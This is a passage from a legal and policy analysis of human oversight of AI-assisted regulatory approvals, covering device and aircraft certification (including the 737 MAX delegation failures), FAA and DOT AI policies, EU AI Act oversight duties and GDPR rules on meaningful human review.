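For Halden's pump to receive an EU certificate, the people who approve it must work for the notified body, have its authorisation to decide, and not have carried out the assessment. In the US, an official with delegated power must make the decision, and the file must record the reasons. Section 517A doesn't require a second person to review the application before approval. Supervisors often do so, but the statutory right to a supervisor's review begins only after the decision.

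EU law is therefore stricter about who decides, while US law gives the applicant a clearer way to challenge the decision. Neither sets a minimum reading time, requires the decision-maker to open the original test results, or requires the file to show which pages they read or whether they formed a view before seeing the software's recommendation. The EU's duty to use qualified staff and the FDA's duty to give reasons both make careless approval harder to defend, but someone can meet either duty on paper after reading very little.

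This mattered less when nobody could write a detailed assessment report without studying the file. Legislators could regulate the author's qualifications and assume that the author had read the file. AI can now produce the report on Halden's pump, with the correct headings and a plausible account of the battery tests, before anyone has read a page. The signature still identifies the person responsible, but it is no longer good evidence that anyone has read the file.

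## Who must decide when an aircraft is certified or released to fly?

Aviation authorities were short of reviewers long before AI could write an assessment. A new airliner comes with far more design data than the FAA's staff can examine, so US law lets the agency delegate much of the work to outsiders, including employees of the company seeking the certificate. These outsiders must be people or organisations made up of people. That requirement did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX from being certified with a fatal flaw, even though many qualified people reviewed it.

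### Who makes the Administrator's findings

The type-certificate provision in the U.S. Code requires the FAA Administrator to investigate the application and carry out or require any tests needed for safety before finding that a design is sound. The applicant must certify that its design data show compliance.

The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* lets the Administrator delegate certification work to a "qualified private person" or to an employee whom that person supervises. The delegate may examine, test and inspect, and may also issue the certificate. The Administrator can withdraw the delegation at any time. Anyone affected by a delegate's action can ask the Administrator to reconsider it, and the Administrator must change or reverse the action if it was unreasonable or unwarranted.

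The FAA calls these delegates designees and says it uses them because it lacks the resources to do everything itself. Some are individuals, such as engineers who approve design data. Since 2005 the agency has also delegated to whole organisations, under a programme set up by its *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005). A manufacturer with such an authorisation (an ODA) has a unit of its own employees who act for the FAA.

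The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005) sets conditions for the company unit that finds whether a product complies. The unit must have "two or more individuals" with the experience and expertise to make that finding. The company must give its members enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. The FAA can reserve particular findings for itself, and nobody in the unit may issue a certificate until the FAA has made those findings.

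There is a good case for this arrangement because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than any outsider could, but they are judging their employer's product on the government's behalf.

### Could software be a delegate?

Under the present wording of the law, an AI program cannot make this decision because it is neither a "person" nor an employee. In general federal law, a "person" is an individual or an organisation such as a company or partnership. The aviation definitions in the U.S. Code add government bodies, trustees and similar representatives. A program also cannot join an organization designation authorization (ODA) unit, which consists of individuals. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* also requires the FAA to approve each individual whom a design company has chosen for its unit since January 2022.

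A company that holds the delegation and has software do the work is a harder case. Two qualified engineers could meet the minimum size for a unit while a program made 10,000 findings in their names. The regulations require a unit to have people with the expertise to find compliance, but they don't specify how those people must do it.

The FAA has some control through the unit's procedures manual, which must describe how the unit performs each function. The agency approves the manual and any changes to it, except for the kinds of change that the manual allows the company to make alone. If a manufacturer wanted to use AI to compare wiring drawings with the safety rules, the FAA could therefore insist on examining the method first, unless the switch to AI was a change the company could make alone.

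### What the FAA's engineers did not see

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which affects how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. It repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

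MCAS was conventional software, and people did the certification work. The FAA delegated more of that work as the project went on, and eventually delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and limited each movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing this change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not.

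In 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. A joint review that year by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess it independently. The review also found signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's ODA unit.

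The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated FAA authority knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, although regulations required Boeing to protect them from interference.

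The FAA's certification engineers could have demanded changes to MCAS but did not know how it had changed. Some of the Boeing employees to whom the FAA had delegated review did know, but they worked for the company whose schedule was at stake. On this point, the two groups' reviews did not work as a double check, because neither group made up for what the other lacked. An AI summary that left out the increase in stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would put an FAA engineer in much the same position, even if everyone involved acted honestly.

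### What Congress changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. If the failure of an airliner feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate findings of compliance for that feature, or the review of its safety assessment, until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react is an example. The restriction does not apply to tasks that the Administrator considers routine.

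The U.S. Code now also requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, even when the agency has delegated certification work. This includes the design and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew. Flight manuals must describe any such system, and manufacturers must report later discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The penalty for a knowing violation can reach $1 million.

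These duties respond directly to what went wrong with MCAS, but they also give the FAA more to read. A manufacturer could disclose a dangerous failure mode on one page of a submission thousands of pages long, and the FAA's engineers would still have to notice it. They have an obvious reason to use AI for that search, and the Act doesn't specify how they must review submissions.

Under a less noticed change, either the applicant or an FAA employee involved in the certification may now appeal a finding about the design. The appeal can go as far as the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, who must explain the decision in writing. The Administrator may then review that decision, but the courts may not. An FAA engineer who worked on the certification can therefore appeal on the grounds that the agency was too lenient, an option passengers don't have.

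The FAA's account of its latest MAX approval shows the change in emphasis. When the FAA (2026) certified the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August, after almost a decade, it said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerts and the engine anti-ice system. The agency had not been this directly involved in reviewing MCAS, although its MAX-7 statement does not specify how much work it delegated.

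### Boeing signs again

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The FAA (2026) returned this authority to Boeing for all aircraft of both types, effective 20 July 2026.

The FAA's main reason was that it saw "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. The two had issued them in alternating weeks for some of these aircraft from September 2025, and the comparison covered eight months. The FAA also said its inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in manufacturing, while continuing to inspect and audit Boeing's production.

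This is better evidence than an assurance from Boeing would have been, because two groups were inspecting the output of the same factories. But the announcement gives no numbers, and similar findings could mean either that both groups caught nearly every defect or that both missed the same ones. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and nobody yet knows whether they will be as strict after the comparison.

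### Type certification in Europe

EASA issues type certificates in the EU, while national authorities generally issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. An airliner's manufacturer needs EASA's approval as a design organisation, and must have engineers who independently check each demonstration of compliance before it is submitted. These engineers work for the manufacturer, as do those in an American ODA unit.

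EASA then decides which parts of the work to examine, based on how likely it is that the manufacturer has overlooked a failure to comply and how much that failure would affect safety. It is more likely to look closely if the design has novel or complex features or the manufacturer is inexperienced. EASA issues the certificate once the manufacturer has declared compliance and EASA's own checks have found no failure to comply.

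The American statute requires the Administrator to find that the aircraft meets the standards. The European rules require only that EASA find no problems in the parts of the file it chooses to examine. The European wording more openly reflects how much of a file this size an authority can review, but it also makes the choice of what to examine one of the most important judgements in the process. If EASA let software rank the parts of a design by risk, the ranking could determine which parts officials never read, even though people signed everything afterwards.

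EASA's executive director decides whether to certify an aircraft and may delegate that power to other agency staff. Software is not staff, so it could not make the decision without a change in the law. If EASA refuses a certificate, the manufacturer can appeal to the agency's Board of Appeal and then to the EU courts.

Authorities also rely on each other. EASA originally accepted much of the FAA's work on the MAX under an EU-US agreement, so its approval did not mean that a second set of engineers had studied MCAS. After the crashes, EASA insisted on its own review and did not let the aircraft return to service until January 2021, about two months after the FAA had.

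### A repair, 360 images and one signature

Release to service after maintenance involves much less paperwork than certification, and the person who signs can usually inspect the aircraft in person. Under rule 145.A.50, which is substantially the same in the EU and the UK, certifying staff must verify that the maintenance organisation has properly carried out all the work ordered before they sign, and there must be no known non-compliance that would endanger the flight. Certifying staff must be at least 21, so the drafters clearly intended the role for humans.

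Suppose a baggage loader tears the skin of an airliner. Mechanics at an EU maintenance company cut out the damage and prepare a patch with 180 fastener holes. The repair instructions require an eddy-current test of every hole, which uses a magnetic field to reveal cracks too small to see. The test produces 360 images, two per hole. An AI reads them and marks three as doubtful. Tomas, the mechanic who will sign the release, opens those three, finds one real crack and has the hole repaired. He signs once the patch is on, but there is another crack in image 214, which the AI did not mark and he did not open.

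At 20 seconds an image, Tomas spent one minute on the three. All 360 would have taken him two hours.

Tomas has not necessarily broken the rule. Certifying staff don't have to repeat their colleagues' work and routinely rely on people who have signed for individual steps. EU rules require those who "carry out or control" a test like this one to be qualified in it. If a qualified inspector had read all the images and signed for them, Tomas could have relied on that signature. But software read them, and the rule doesn't specify whether merely supervising the software counts as controlling the test.

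Whether the release was lawful may depend on the repair instructions. If they require an inspector to evaluate every hole, the company has not done the work as ordered, and Tomas should not have signed. If approved instructions allow the software to clear images alone, the release may be lawful. In that case, whoever approved the software for this use made the most important judgement earlier, much as the FAA's altitude maps largely determine the outcome of a drone request before anyone makes it.

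The condition about known dangers gives less protection than it seems. The crack in image 214 was visible, but nobody knew about it because nobody looked. However, the software may well find cracks that a tired inspector would miss, so a company that banned it might end up with more cracked aircraft in service.

American law also requires a human signature for work like this. The U.S. Code defines an "airman" as an individual, and the term includes a person directly in charge of inspecting or repairing aircraft. FAA regulations bar mechanics from using their certificates unless they understand the manufacturer's current instructions for the job. Neither system specifies how many of the 360 images the signer must open. Tomas could at least pick a few holes that the software had passed and watch them being retested, but an official approving an airliner from a summary has no such quick check.

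### Rules for the FAA's own staff

The FAA's clearest instructions to its staff on generative AI were in Notice N 1370.52, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025). Employees could use only approved tools and had to discuss their use with a manager. They had to review all output for validity, accuracy and completeness, and could not cite generative AI as "direct evidence or authority for a determination/decision".

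The ban on citing AI sensibly required an engineer who wanted to reject a design to point to a test result or a regulation, not a chatbot's opinion. But an engineer could still accept the chatbot's opinion, find a regulation to support it, and comply with the ban by leaving the AI out of the explanation. That would make the AI's influence harder for others to detect.

The notice has almost certainly lapsed. Its stated cancellation date was 23 March 2026. Under the agency's rules on directives, which the FAA (2026) reissued at the end of March, a notice lasts no more than a year unless the responsible office extends it or gives it a new number. By 1 December it was missing from the list of active directives in the FAA's *Orders & Notices*, and no title on that list mentioned AI. The FAA may have unpublished internal instructions.

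A broader Department of Transportation (DOT) order, Order 1351.41, *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), also applies to all the department's staff, including the FAA's. When they use AI for a "final DOT action document", a qualified and responsible DOT employee must review and validate the results. The published copy is dated 26 August 2026 but gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so it is unclear exactly when the order took effect.

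For FAA decisions, the order is stricter than the government-wide memorandum M-25-21, which does not require a human to make the final decision. But the order asks the employee to validate the AI's results, which is a narrower task than assessing the application. An employee could satisfy it by confirming that every regulation cited in an AI-drafted refusal exists and says what the draft claims, without opening the applicant's safety case.

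The order also does not cover AI that regulated companies use. If Boeing's ODA unit had AI check a design, the order would not require a DOT employee to validate the result, even though the unit acts for the FAA. The FAA would have to require that validation in the unit's procedures manual or reserve the finding for itself. Parts of DOT can also ask for a waiver if they have a "compelling business reason".

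### Seven days to save the evidence

The order requires the department to keep generative AI prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them automatically. Official records are exempt, but staff must move them from the AI tool to a proper recordkeeping system. Whether something is a record depends on its business purpose, not on whether AI produced it.

An AI-drafted memo that an engineer adopts and files should therefore survive, but the instructions that produced it are much less certain to. Suppose an FAA specialist asks an AI tool whether Northline's drone plan is safe, gets a doubtful answer, then asks for the best argument in favour of approval and files the second answer. Unless the specialist also treats the first exchange as a record, it disappears a week later, and an investigator who opens the file after an accident will find a confident memo with no sign of the tool's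 earlier doubt.

Seven days is short for these procedures. An applicant for a drone waiver has 30 days to answer an FAA request for information, so the AI exchange that prompted the request may be deleted before the answer arrives. Anyone who later checks the review will depend on what the reviewer chose to save. There are reasons to delete some records, since prompts can contain trade secrets and storing every prompt would make the useful ones hard to find.

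The rules for manufacturers are stricter. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an ODA holder to keep the data behind each design approval, and the records of how a unit member reached it, for as long as the authorisation lasts. The holder must keep records for routine airworthiness certificates for two years. These rules don't mention AI prompts, but a company that deleted the only account of how its unit reached a finding would have trouble showing that it had complied.

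### AI and drone waivers

Executive Order 14307, which President Trump signed on 6 June 2025, directed the FAA to begin deploying AI tools to help review waiver applications under part 107, the rules that apply to Northline. The FAA had 120 days to begin, until 4 October 2025.

*When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing It*, a trade commentary by Evans, reports that the FAA uses purpose-built AI tools to compare waiver applications with fixed criteria, and that individual inspectors also put their own questions to approved chatbots. Both are plausible, but the article cites no FAA document that shows either in use on waivers, and the notice it relies on was a general policy for all staff. No public FAA document or government audit appears to describe the tools, their error rates or the number of waivers they have affected. The DOT order requires the department to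 publish an inventory of its AI uses, which ought to include these tools.

Evans points out that if inspectors write their own prompts, two of them may ask different questions about similar applications. A tool trained on past decisions may also favour plans that resemble those approved before. Either problem would be easier to detect if the FAA kept the prompts.

The FAA has also opened another route for drone operations that do not fit its existing rules. Under *Implementing Section 927 Waiver Process for Certain Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (2026), an FAA team will evaluate each request and issue a final approval or denial. The notice mentions neither AI nor any way to appeal. The FAA says it will do the same safety analysis as for an exemption, the older route, but without public notice and comment. It expects to use the new route mainly where comments would add little. Still, neighbours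 or local pilots who might spot a hazard will have no formal chance to report it under this route.

An applicant has some ways to challenge a refusal. Suppose the FAA refuses Northline because an AI system flagged that its 48-minute flight exceeds the drone's 40-minute limit, and nobody asked whether a second crew would collect the drone at the far end. The Administrative Procedure Act entitles Northline to a brief statement of the grounds for the refusal. Its quickest remedy is then probably to file a new application that explains the second crew. It can also petition a federal court of appeals to review a final FAA order, and normally has 60 days to do so. The court will accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and it relies on the agency's record, which may not show that AI played any part.

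People on the ground could in principle use the same procedure to challenge a waiver that the FAA should have refused, if they can show a substantial interest. The FAA publishes the part 107 waivers it grants, so they could find out about it. But they would have to notice it within the 60 days, and they could not tell from the published waiver whether anyone had read the application.

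## What human oversight does the EU AI Act require, and of which systems?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has an article on human oversight of AI, which legislators did not have in mind when they gave people the task of approving insulin pumps and airliners. The article applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, which usually do not include tools that help an approver assess a product. The Act has more effect on tools that score individual people and on AI built into the products being approved.

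The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, such as recruitment software. The date for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, is now 2 August 2028.

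### What people must be able to do

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. The software company is the provider of the program that read Daniel's chest scan, and the hospital is the deployer. An authority that develops a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The amended text, given in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the software, specify measures for the hospital to take, or both. These measures must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, enable the people in charge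 of oversight to do five things.

One is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. A radiologist would need to know, for example, that the company tested the program only on adults. If the hospital replaces its scanner and the program suddenly marks 75% of scans as normal instead of 60%, someone should be able to see the change and investigate.

The system must also enable the people overseeing it to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Article 14 seems to let the provider do this either by putting a warning on the screen or by hiding the program's answer until the radiologist has recorded their own. Only experiments can show whether either method helps radiologists catch more errors.

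They must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If the program prints "0.8" beside a scan, the number might mean an 80% chance of disease, or only that the scan looks more suspicious than 80% of the others. A radiologist who confuses the two could badly misjudge the patient's risk.

The last two abilities concern control. People must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it safely. For the scan program, stopping safely might mean sending every waiting scan to a radiologist. Halden's insulin pump is harder to stop safely, because switching it off may endanger the patient.

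Article 14 requires only that people be able to do these things. If the radiologists could override every result but never looked at any, the program might still comply.

### What the deployer must do

Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't say that overseers need time, though "support" could be read to include it. Otherwise, the hospital may organise its staff as it likes.

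Deployers must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, whereas the US Department of Transportation keeps AI prompts for seven days. Before first using most kinds of Annex III system, a public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe its arrangements for human oversight.

The Act requires an actual human check only for remote biometric identification, which compares a person's face or other features with a database, typically at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is because a wrong match can have serious consequences and is likely when the database is large. If a system wrongly matches one face in 100,000, a search of a million faces will produce about ten false matches.

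The EU or a member state can drop the second check by law for police, migration, border and asylum work where it considers the check disproportionate. But police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. The Act's legislators therefore knew how to require human involvement in an individual decision, but did not require it for safety approvals.

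### Is the approver's own tool high-risk?

Suppose Halden's notified body uses AI to read the pump's file and recommend an outcome. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk.

The first concerns products. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the Annex I laws, or is itself such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The notified body's tool is not part of the pump, and it stays in the notified body's office when the pump goes to a patient. Since July, the Act has counted AI systems as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety, and a tool that overlooks a leaking battery seal does endanger patients. However, the provider must still intend the system to be a safety component of a product, which this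 tool is not.

A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III has no general entry for product approvals. Its infrastructure entry covers safety components in the operation of road traffic, digital infrastructure and utilities, but not aviation or certification.

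So a tool that recommends certifying an airliner is not high-risk, but one that filters applications for a job at the airline generally is. This distinction makes more sense as a way to protect fundamental rights, which Annex III is largely about, than as a way to prevent deaths. Other laws also already regulate who may certify an airliner. Annex VII of the device regulation, not the AI Act, requires people to make the decisions at Halden's notified body.

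The European Commission cannot easily fill this gap. It can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas, and product certification does not clearly fall under any of them.

Article 4 requires everyone who provides or deploys AI professionally to support the AI literacy of their staff. This applies to the notified body even though its tool is not high-risk. The July amendments weakened this duty, so the notified body does not have to guarantee that any assessor reaches a particular level of literacy.

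### Tools that score people

Approvals of people are more likely to involve a high-risk system. Hana's employer used software to score her inspections and withdraw her authorisation. Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so this software would be high-risk. This applies even though she inspects aircraft, because the Act's special treatment of aviation products does not extend to Annex III.

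Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the assessment of training performance among the uses of AI in aviation. Annex III also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes or watches for cheating in tests at training institutions, so software that marks a mechanic's examination at a training school would probably be high-risk. If the aviation authority holds the examination itself, the software's status depends on whether the entry is limited to training institutions, and the entry's wording is ambiguous on this point.

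Ines's medical certificate fits less well. Annex III includes tools that decide whether people qualify for essential public assistance and services, but a certificate gives her permission to work, not assistance. The employment entry also seems a poor fit for Marek, the self-employed drone pilot. Its heading mentions "access to self-employment", but the uses listed under it concern recruitment and working relationships, not permits from an authority.

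Part of the software in Ines's case may still be high-risk by the other route. A program that reads heart traces may be a medical device, and if device law requires a notified body to assess it, the AI Act's oversight rules will apply. The program that combines the result with her age and medical history to estimate her risk in flight might fall outside those rules, so the authority could have strong oversight of the heart reading but none of the refusal.

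Annex III also has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exception could cover software that checks whether a job application is complete. Hana's score does not qualify, because a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work. The profiling rule applies only to systems already on the list, so a tool that profiles licence applicants is not high-risk for that reason alone.

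According to Recital 9 in the July regulation's preamble, bias in software that scores applications for public permits or licences can restrict people's rights or keep some groups from public services. The recital explains Article 4a, which deals with data and does not require a person to check the scores. The article allows an authority, exceptionally and under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, but it does not itself oblige the authority to look for bias.

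Like the GDPR's recitals, this one cannot create a duty. It even supports the view that most licensing tools are not high-risk, because licensing tools appear in it as an example of "other AI systems", after the discussion of high-risk ones.

### AI inside a medical device

Medical devices are in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act applies to them alongside device law. An AI-enabled device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The notified body then checks the AI requirements, including Article 14, as part of the same assessment. It may use an AI tool to do this, and that tool would not have to meet Article 14 itself.

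Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body but write in a personal capacity, criticise this arrangement. The assessment rules that legislators wrote for a product determine whether its AI counts as high-risk, and those rules may not reflect the particular risks of AI.

The narrower definition of a safety component matters when AI is only one part of a device. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify. In Halden's pump, AI that detects a blocked tube would qualify under the first test and AI that sets the dose under the second. AI that reminds the patient to order supplies probably would not. AI that saves battery power would qualify if a fault could stop the pump, so the definition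 is broader than the list of exclusions suggests. The definition is irrelevant to Daniel's scan program, which is itself a device.

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, wanted the AI requirements for devices to be contained in device law alone. Legislators gave machinery manufacturers a similar arrangement but refused it for devices. However, they told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where manufacturers may skip AI Act requirements because product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. A pending revision of device law could again change how it relates to the AI Act.

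A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Aviation's separate route

Aviation is in Section B of Annex I, and the Act hardly regulates Section B products directly. The aviation entry concerns unmanned aircraft, but the result is much the same for an airliner: Articles 14 and 26 do not apply to the AI on board. Instead, when the Commission makes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account", which leaves it more freedom than if it had to copy them. Those requirements include Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

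The original Act added this instruction to the parts of Regulation 2018/1139 on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The July amendments extended it to pilot training and medical assessment, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The extension to medical assessment does not help Ines much, because the instruction covers only AI that is a safety component, and software used to assess her file at the authority's office is unlikely to be one.

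EASA is drafting rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the Act's high-risk requirements. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA did not include the second proposal when it listed its recent AI work in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

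In the same paper, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels according to the user's role. The table applies these levels to software like the program that read Tomas's 360 images of fastener holes. That example does not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | With the fastener images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Sorts and archives the images |
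| 1 | Assists a person who analyses or decides | Marks doubtful images for an inspector who reads all 360 |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Clears images while an inspector watches and can overrule it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Clears images overnight with no inspector on duty |

Software's level depends on what people do with its output as well as on the program. Tomas's company might call its software Level 1 because it supports a mechanic who signs, but the software passed 357 images that nobody opened, which is closer to Level 2.

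EASA's guidance on Level 3, which covers operations where the human user is remote or absent, is still a draft. EASA (2026) published it in June for comment until 12 August.

EASA proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation company may not need formal qualification, meaning proof that it is reliable enough for the task, if people fully and independently verify its output. If the company relies on the output without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Tomas's company should therefore either have an inspector read every image or prove that the software is reliable enough to use without that check.

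EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests asking whether the person's expected role is realistic. It says much less about authorities' own tools. In a conference paper, it advises authorities to identify where AI is in use, including in their own processes, but the paper sets no rule about who must read an application.

### A system people can oversee, and a decision nobody made

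The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in place, so an organisation may have to comply with both. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a system, while Article 22 of the GDPR applies depending on whether a person took a meaningful part in a particular decision.

Suppose Hana's employer complies fully with the AI Act. Its trained supervisor, Olek, can see which defect reports lowered each inspector's score, override any result and stop the software. He is responsible for 400 inspectors and spends most of his time watching the overall error rate. One night the software withdraws Hana's authorisation because of three defect reports. Olek never opens her case. If he had, he would have noticed within five minutes that two of the reports concern parts that somebody else replaced after her inspection.

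The system satisfies Article 14, since Olek could have corrected the result. The decision about Hana is still solely automated because he took no part in it, so Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. If Olek had read all three reports and decided for himself, Article 22 would not have prohibited the decision. The system could still have breached Article 14, for example if its developer had given him no way to stop it.

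Hana would have to find out that nobody had reviewed the software's decision. The employer must keep the software's logs for at least six months, and they may show when it withdrew her authorisation. But the Act expressly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification.

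## When does human review count as meaningful in law?

Olek never opened Hana's case, so he didn't review it at all. Suppose he had opened it, looked at the score for ten seconds and clicked "confirm". Article 22 and the UK articles that replaced it don't specify how much more he would have had to do for his review to count as meaningful. Most of what is known comes from regulators' guidance and a few court cases about drivers, loans and insurance.

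### The regulators' criteria

The EU's basic text is the 2018 guidelines of the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint group of national data-protection authorities. Under the guidelines, human oversight of a decision must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result without any actual influence on it does not count as oversight. The organisation should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

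Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a reviewer's job must include the power to change the outcome. A prison officer who receives a prisoner's computer-generated risk score doesn't meet this requirement, because the officer can't change the score or the judge's parole decision. Reviewers must also understand both the subject matter and the system.

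The Spanish criteria include independence, which the EU guidelines don't mention by name. Reviewers may lack independence if their employer limits how many results they may dispute, or if disputing a result harms their position. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may also discourage staff from questioning it. Boeing's delegated engineers had the formal power to object to a design, but many felt pressure not to.

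The AEPD also calculates that a person who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a working day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute. It concludes that this would not generally be feasible, however well qualified the person is.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a draft for comment in March 2025, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and its final guidance that July. For human intervention to be meaningful, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft also required reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated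 driver blocking* (2026).

In the UK, the ICO applies its draft criteria to every decision about a person. The reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, have the power to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the result. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

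California's binding rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A business can avoid that part if people are sufficiently involved in the decision. According to the National Law Review, those people must know how to interpret the software's output and analyse it together with other relevant information. They must also be able to change the final decision. The rules protect consumers, including workers, in their dealings with businesses, and do not bind the FAA or the FDA.

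The table compares four of these tests. The Dutch guidance broadly agrees with them on authority and information.

| Condition | EU guidelines | Spain | UK draft | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Power to change it, free from pressure | Discretion and authority to alter it | Power to alter it |
| Competence | Competence to change the decision | Knowledge of the subject and the system | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Ability to interpret and use the output |
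| Information | All the relevant data | Case data, plus context the system left out | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
| Time | No separate requirement | Enough for each decision | Review before the decision takes effect | No separate requirement |
| Actual assessment | Actual influence on the result | Diligence, which the organisation must check | Active review of every decision | Review and analysis |

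The tests agree most closely on authority, which is the easiest condition to document because a job description is usually enough. They differ most on time. Under the EU guidelines, an organisation could argue that it never promised its reviewers a minimum review time, but it would still have to explain how they considered all the relevant data in the time they had.

Guidance from a European data-protection authority does not bind the courts, and the British text is still a draft. Precedents are also scarce, according to the Dutch consultation document. The most useful one concerns a company whose written procedure looked good.

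### The Uber and Ola drivers

A group of London drivers, backed by their union, brought claims in the Netherlands against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had permanently closed four of the drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the information from the software.

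The two employees also had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation, found that there had been "meaningful human intervention", and rejected the drivers' claim, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* recounts.

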